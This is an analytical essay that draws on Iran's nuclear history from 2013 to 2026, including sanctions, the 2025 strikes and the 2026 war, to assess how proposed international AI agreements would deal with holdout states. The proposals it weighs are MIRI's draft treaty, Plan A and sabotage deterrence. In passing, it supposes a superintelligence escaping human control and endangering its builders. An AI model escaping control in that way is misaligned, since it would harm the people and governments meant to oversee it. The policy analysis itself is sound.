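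In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) reached an interim agreement. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and diluted or converted its 20% uranium in return for about $7 billion of sanctions relief. The full agreement followed in July 2015. For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and for ten years it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges. It also accepted much closer inspection. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months, which would leave more time to respond if it tried.

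The United States also gave up its earlier demand that Iran stop enriching altogether. In 2005 Iran had offered European governments an arrangement that would have started with about 3,000 centrifuges, but it got no deal. Ten years later it was allowed 5,060. This fits a theory by Bas and Coe, who expect deals to stop a nuclear programme either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, even though the threat behind it is an attack instead of sanctions. A state that expects such a deal has a reason to refuse an early one and keep building.

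President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The United States restored its sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them step by step. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching uranium to 60%.

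The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's rule of thumb, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

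The United States and Iran began new talks on 12 April 2025, with Oman as mediator, according to The Iran Primer's *Timeline*. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, two days before the next round of talks was due. On 22 June the United States also struck Iran, hitting Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant built into a mountain. The fighting lasted 12 days, and Iran then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites.

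In August, Britain, France and Germany started "snapback", a procedure that the 2015 agreement had created so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of UN sanctions. If one of the parties complained that Iran was seriously violating the agreement, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a decision any permanent member could veto. Russia and China proposed a delay, but the Council rejected it, and the sanctions returned in late September.

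Russia and China said the return of the UN sanctions was legally void and did not bind them. The procedure could formally restore the sanctions but could not compel countries to enforce them. China's refusal mattered a great deal because it was already buying most of Iran's oil despite American sanctions.

### The war of 2026

In early 2026, the United States assembled its largest force of warships and aircraft in the Middle East in decades to press Iran into a deal (Associated Press, *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program*, 2026). The Iranian government had also just faced nationwide protests. On 24 February, the two countries were preparing for talks in Geneva on 26 February. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

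The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with many senior officials and commanders. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, misunderstood Iran's programme and its negotiating position, and that his accounts probably helped convince Trump that the talks were going nowhere. The association campaigns for arms control and considers the war illegal, but it bases this criticism on Witkoff's own briefings to reporters. If it is right, the attack resulted partly from the kind of misjudgement that can lead to a mistaken preventive war, although here the programme was real and the mistake was about what Iran would agree to.

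A ceasefire took effect on 8 April. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate over the nuclear programme and sanctions. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that they had not made enough progress by the deadline of 17 August. On 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) still described the talks as stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though they had not returned to full-scale war, and the United States was enforcing a naval blockade.

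American statements in November were inconsistent. After his party lost badly in the midterm elections, President Trump gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy could avert another round of major fighting, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). Vice President JD Vance had written to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council to propose direct talks. But on 12 November Trump said he did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities, according to *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

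Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in December that Iran would negotiate if the United States was serious. He wanted Washington either to meet seven Iranian demands or to build enough trust to discuss them. In Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), he describes Iran's policy as ending the war permanently and preventing further attacks. An American promise not to attack again is thus central to what Iran wants, but Iran faces a severe form of the assurance dilemma because such a promise is hard to believe after two attacks that interrupted negotiations.

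### The missing uranium

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants, but it is much less clear what happened to the enriched uranium. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has never disclosed its fate. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr.

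| Question | What the IAEA knew in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| How much 60% uranium does Iran have? | An estimated 440.9 kg in June 2025, with no check since |
| Where is it? | Some is probably in tunnels at Isfahan |
| Does Iran have a working enrichment plant? | The known ones were wrecked, but the status of the new one at Isfahan is unknown |

The plant at Isfahan worries the agency most. In a confidential report of 13 November, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnels as the uranium. The agency also noted regular traffic at the tunnel entrance and asked to take an inventory as soon as possible. The Arms Control Association infers that the agency fears Iran may be moving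 uranium to the plant, though the traffic could have other explanations, such as repairs.

IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The agency suggested in its November report that Iran could start with "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring confused the victim with the aggressor (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

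Iran may well have something to hide. But even a government with no plans for a bomb would have reason to keep inspectors out while it expected another attack, because an accurate inventory of its uranium could also serve as a list of targets. Saddam Hussein's Iraq faced the same problem over inspections of its palaces. The uncertainty may also help Iran bargain, since the United States would presumably offer concessions to learn where the uranium is.

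### What the Iranian record supports

Sanctions gave Iran a reason to bargain, but the 2015 agreement came only after the United States made the terms acceptable to Iran by allowing some enrichment. Supporters of the agreement believe that sanctions brought Iran to the table and that the United States then threw away the result. The fall in Iran's oil exports makes the first claim plausible, as does Hassan Rouhani's election as president in 2013 after he promised to get the sanctions eased. But six years of tightening sanctions had not stopped the number of centrifuges from growing.

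Events after 2018 support the second part. American sanctions were at least as severe as before, and by 2020 Iran's oil exports had fallen below their 2013 level. Yet Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 3.67% to 60%. The United States had restored sanctions while Iran was complying, so Iran had little reason to expect that another concession would bring lasting relief. This is one of the clearest cases in which similar pressure on the same state had opposite results, but the comparison is imperfect. In 2012 the United States had the Europeans, Russia and China more or less on its side, while after 2018 it acted largely alone. Either the broken promise or the loss of that support could explain the difference.

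Critics reply that the agreement only deferred the problem, because Iran kept its scientists and centrifuges and the limits would have expired one by one. This is true, but one of the important limits, which restricted Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, would have lasted until 2031. Instead, Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60% by 2025. The critics have a stronger case about the years after 2031, when Iran could have enriched on an industrial scale with an economy free of sanctions. Nobody can know whether it would then have built a bomb, or whether the six powers could have negotiated an extension.

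Force has also achieved no more than a delay. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* accepts that the strikes set the programme back but argues that they cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb. President Trump said in November that he would attack again because "long term, it's the only answer". The strikes certainly deprived Iran of its main enrichment plants, which would take years to replace. But uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment, so a small hidden plant could finish the work if Iran still has the uranium and enough centrifuges. The delay could therefore be years or only months.

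The two ways of gaining time also had different drawbacks. Under the 2015 agreement, the other powers gave up the leverage of sanctions and let Iran earn more money, some of which it could spend on missiles and armed groups. The 2026 war closed a strait vital to shipping. The commander of the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in December that traffic through it had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, a drop of about 95%. He had a motive to exaggerate, but Vance himself blamed the war, and its effect on prices, for his party's defeat in the midterms.

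Opponents of the strikes believe the attacks convinced Iran that it needs a bomb. *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), an opinion article from the first week of the June 2025 fighting, warned that people might look back on the attack as the moment an Iranian bomb became inevitable. Iraq's response to the Osirak raid is a precedent. Iran's leaders can also compare their own experience with that of Libya, which was attacked after it disarmed, and North Korea, which has not been attacked since it built its bombs.

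Even with a stronger motive, Iran might not build a bomb. Israel and the United States have shown that they can find and kill Iran's leaders, so rushing to build one could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Iran also has less money, fewer plants and probably fewer experts than it had in early 2025. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had decided to build a bomb, but with the inspectors gone, such a decision might stay secret.

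The best-documented harm from using force is the damage to inspection. Before June 2025 the IAEA could say how much 60% enriched uranium Iran had to within a fraction of a kilogram, but now it cannot say with confidence where any of it is. Israel and the United States therefore have to guess how close Iran is to a bomb, and Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken wars when states have to guess. In the earlier example, a state attacks once it thinks there is more than a 25% chance of a secret programme. With no inspectors in the tunnels at Isfahan, unexplained traffic at the entrance could raise an estimate above that threshold.

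## How would an AI agreement deal with a state that refuses it?

Sanctions and air strikes have delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, and the main proposals for restraining AI would use similar tools against a state that refused to join. An agreement might need those tools soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

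### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, from November 2025, would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to continue safely. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than some leading models of 2025 needed. Members would also have to use monitored data centres to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

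Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, would slow AI down without stopping it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would move the chips to data centres that both could audit, and together raise a shared ceiling on AI's capabilities.

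A third approach needs no treaty. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argued that great powers can deter each other with threats of sabotage. If one of them tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction. They think it already describes the position of the leading powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

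| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Sabotage threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | Monitored chips and help for poorer countries | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth | None, since there is nothing to join |
| Chip denial | Members refuse to sell to non-members | Chip makers sell only to licensed customers | Governments keep dangerous AI from rogue actors |
| Force | Cyber operations, seizure of chips or military strikes, as a last resort | Disabling or destroying data centres if the deal fails | Cyberattacks or strikes on data centres |
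| Who decides | A council of the United States and China, but any member may act first | Mainly the United States and China | Each power for itself |

MIRI's draft gives the most detailed steps between chip denial and force. Members could restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. A MIRI post on non-member states adds bans on importing those states' AI services, so that their companies could not undercut competitors that bear the cost of monitoring. Except in emergencies, members would try such measures before using force.

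Under MIRI's draft, a member with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence could attack before the council had met. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

The draft also includes terms meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its chipmaking equipment and its large groups of chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other members could still use force.

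Plan A makes a breakdown of the deal less dangerous by letting each power disable or destroy the other's chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two methods. Each power could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or they could build their data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A rival could destroy the machines there without killing anyone or attacking the other power's territory. Neither method would work on a state that never joined and got its chips elsewhere.

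### How AI chips differ from nuclear material

All three proposals borrow from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but AI is easier to contain in some ways and harder in others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoints | Reactors, enrichment plants and their parts | A few companies make the best chips and the machines that produce them |
| Visibility | An enrichment plant can fit inside a mountain | A very large data centre is hard to hide, but a small one is not |
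| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | Useful in most of the economy |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | Anyone with the files can copy a trained model |
| Resources needed | Roughly fixed by physics | Fall quickly every year |

Chip production has narrower chokepoints than the nuclear trade. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. China is trying to reproduce each step, but MIRI describes its progress as slow. If the United States, China and their close allies all refused to sell to a holdout, that state would find it almost impossible to make competitive chips.

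Large data centres are also easier to find than some nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. But a holdout might not need to host the chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, points out that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used from another country over the internet. A ban on chip sales therefore has to cover rented computing power too, or at least provide for monitoring how customers use it.

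AI's civilian value makes both rewards and restrictions more powerful. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching its own uranium, but most countries would want AI chips for ordinary business. MIRI's draft would let members keep running existing models, so joining would not mean giving up AI. AI's civilian value also makes an agreement harder to keep, because each member's companies would lose money whenever it restricted AI.

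The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that a developer can give away a copy of a model and still have it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. All the advantages of chip denial therefore depend on acting before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so a later agreement would have to control the small groups of chips that could run it.

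### Why a limit that works today may fail later

Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year as researchers find better methods. A poor state that is harmless today could therefore become dangerous without buying any more chips.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today. By the calculations of Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s running continuously perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, so they would need 2,000 years. If the requirement falls to a third each year, after about seven years they could train the model in one. The table gives the wait for states with more chips and for different rates of progress:

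| Chips the state has | Requirement falls 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19 years | 7 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 9 years | 3 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 years | 13 months | 3 months |

The state's chips would also wear out, and MIRI expects this to shrink the stock of chips outside an agreement. But if the state lost half its chips every three years while the computing power needed for the dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, the share of that computing power it could supply would still grow about 2.4-fold each year.

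Lowering the limits to keep up would mean monitoring ever smaller groups of chips. If one consumer computer were eventually enough, limits on computing power would fail. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or reduces the computing power needed to train them. The first column of the table shows how much time such a ban might gain if it slowed progress without stopping it.

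A research ban might be feasible because there are few key staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. MIRI proposes paying former developers to do safer work and threatening to arrest those who move abroad to continue. A holdout state could still recruit some of them, and it would need only a few good researchers to gain a great deal.

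Plan A limits research less strictly and relies more on speed. The AI Futures Project calculates that the 1.5% of chips a cheating power might hide would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, so the project wants to finish the necessary safety work in about that time. A critic on the forum where the project announced the scenario argued that before then, someone might publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Even if the two governments kept such a method to themselves, each could use it without the other knowing.

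According to *Additional research for Plan A*, AI researcher Tom Davidson objects that Plan A also builds up "dry tinder", meaning large numbers of chips that would be available for a race if the rules collapsed. MIRI's draft would let the council cap chip production, which would reduce that danger but give up more of the economic benefit.

### How far AI has already spread

A state that refuses the agreement can already download models that were close to the best of 2025. Scher and colleagues cite China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about four and five times as much computing power to train, respectively, as the agreement they drafted would allow.

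An agreement between the United States and China could stop companies in both countries from releasing more such models, but it could not recall those already released. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could keep people from using them. To prevent large improvements, their draft instead limits further training of these models to 10²³ operations, but a state that refused to join could ignore that limit if it had enough chips.

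Computing power is spreading as well. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that large-scale chip smuggling to China was already happening and would continue if Washington lifted most controls on sales to other countries. The exact number of smuggled chips is unknown, and they would be the hardest chips for a coalition to trace.

Governments have spread chips legally too. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* quotes an American official who said one deal could put the most powerful AI training site of 2029 in the United Arab Emirates. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* reports that in August 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 he agreed to sales of a chip nearly six times as powerful as the Nvidia model then allowed (FDD, 2025). The United States tightened its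 limits again in November 2026. In the 1980s it had put Pakistan's help in Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan from building a nuclear bomb. A coalition that relied on denying chips would face similar temptations whenever a sale brought money or influence.

### Would a holdout have little to lose?

Many of the countries most able to build advanced AI, other than the United States and China, trade heavily with one or both of them and so have a lot to lose from sanctions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that Europe and other "bridge powers" could pool enough chips to produce leading models within a few years, although keeping up would take much more investment. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. If Miller is right that the threat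 of sanctions works best on dependent states, most of these countries would join the agreement or hold back before anyone had to punish them.

An isolated state is harder to influence. In the earlier deterrence example, such a state scored 3 if it complied, 6 if it defied the powers and went unpunished, and 2 if they punished it, so deterring it took a 75% chance of punishment. Suppose membership also brings access to AI worth 2 points. Complying is then worth 5, so a 25% chance of punishment is enough. A coalition against nuclear weapons rarely has a benefit this useful to offer.

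That reward is worth less if the state can get most of it without joining. If smuggled chips and downloaded models already give a state that refuses 1.5 of the 2 points, defiance is worth 7.5 points when it succeeds and 3.5 when the powers punish it. The chance of punishment needed to deter it rises from 25% to about 63%. The spread of AI weakens the incentives the coalition can offer as well as its ability to deny the technology. Russia and North Korea are already under American chip controls, so threatening to cut them off would add little. Offering to lift the controls might do more, if they believed the offer.

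Fear of the technology could deter a holdout even without punishment, since a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger its builder too. Suppose the isolated state would score −20 in such a disaster. Building superintelligence is then better than complying only if the state puts the chance of disaster below about 12%. A government that accepted MIRI's view of the danger would put the chance well above that, and so would not build it.

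A government that doubted the danger would see only the gains from the technology. Holdouts would therefore tend to be the states least worried about it, which might also be the least careful with it. This is another selection effect, so a coalition cannot count on a holdout to share its fear. A ruler who expected to lose power might even go ahead despite the danger. The coalition would have to rely mostly on denying such states chips.

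### Escalation and mistaken attacks

Force is most dangerous against a holdout that can retaliate. Several possible holdouts, including Russia and North Korea, have nuclear weapons. Members of MIRI's proposed coalition would agree not to treat one another's justified attacks as acts of aggression, but that agreement would not bind a holdout. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing to AGI, and a plan that relies on sabotage could lead to the same kind of war.

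Scher and colleagues answer that an explicit threat is more likely to deter a project and so make an attack unnecessary. They also think attackers could usually shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby. Barnett adds that leaders who feared AI enough to stop developing it would probably fear it enough to enforce the rules on others.

Barnett's reply makes sense if the fear is strong. Suppose attacking a nuclear-armed holdout carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war that would do the coalition 100 units of harm, and a disaster caused by the holdout's project would do 1,000. If the attack would end the project for good, the coalition should attack whenever it puts the chance of disaster above 0.5%. Scher and colleagues use a 10% chance of extinction as their example, and at that level the threat would be highly credible. But the strikes on Iran only delayed its nuclear program,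 and a coalition might have to repeat its attacks and risk war each time.

If a coalition attacked projects that each had a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, 199 of every 200 attacks would hit projects that would not have caused one. MIRI's draft makes such mistakes more likely by presuming that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations without causing a disaster, so a holdout might not understand why anyone would bomb it for training a similar model.

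Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict which abilities a model will have before training it. Barnett warns that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. This uncertainty is a better reason for the coalition to be cautious about its own projects than to attack someone else's.

Sabotage threats have less precise red lines, since each power would judge for itself when a rival's project amounted to a bid for dominance. A government might mistake a project to cure diseases for such a bid, or fail to notice a real one. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* recommends announcing the thresholds early, while the stakes are lower, so that governments know what would provoke an attack. MIRI's draft gives thresholds, but its chief administrator could change some of them immediately for up to 30 days, and a state outside the coalition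 would have no say.

### Who would restrain the two powers?

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would control chip transfers, inspect other countries' training runs and decide when to change the agreement. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave its founders special rights. Resentment of such unequal terms could lead even states with no interest in superintelligence to refuse the agreement.

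Scher and colleagues defend the council by arguing that it reflects where AI is being developed and can decide quickly. They expect other powerful states to bargain for seats. In Plan A, other countries would get benefits and could check compliance, although Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The multi-sovereign proposal shares power most widely, giving every participating nation significant means to monitor and halt dangerous projects. This would limit the two powers' control but increase the risk of error. If each government had a 2% chance of launching a mistaken attack in a year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 4% with two governments and 18% with ten.

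Holdouts may also fear what the great powers would do with their own AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public promises that it would suffer for breaking, or design AI systems and government procedures that make using AI in this way difficult. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the rules governing an AI model's behaviour include respect for other countries' sovereignty.

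They see two problems with any such promise. The gains from overwhelming power might outweigh any penalty for breaking the promise, and a later government might have different aims. They conclude that full reassurance would be very difficult if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and keep it.

The United States can more easily dissuade a rival from attacking if the rival is less certain that the United States will gain such power. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give such power to anyone, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined chance is 10%. If the rival counts the loss of its independence as 100 points of harm and a preventive war as 8, it should attack. Reducing the 40% estimate to 30% lowers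 the combined chance to 7.5%, which is enough to prevent the attack. If the rival were certain of the first two claims, the United States would have to reduce that estimate to below 8%.

Patell and Guest are concerned with rivals that might attack the United States, but a holdout deciding whether to join has a similar worry, because it would give up its own route to advanced AI while the two strongest powers kept most of the world's chips. MIRI's draft offers some coercive assurance, since it forbids using force to change a government or take territory and requires attacks to end once the threat is gone. Iraq's experience suggests that a holdout would want more than a written promise. Letting smaller members help inspect American and Chinese data centres, or hold some of the switches that could disable them, would give the holdout a better reason to believe the promise.
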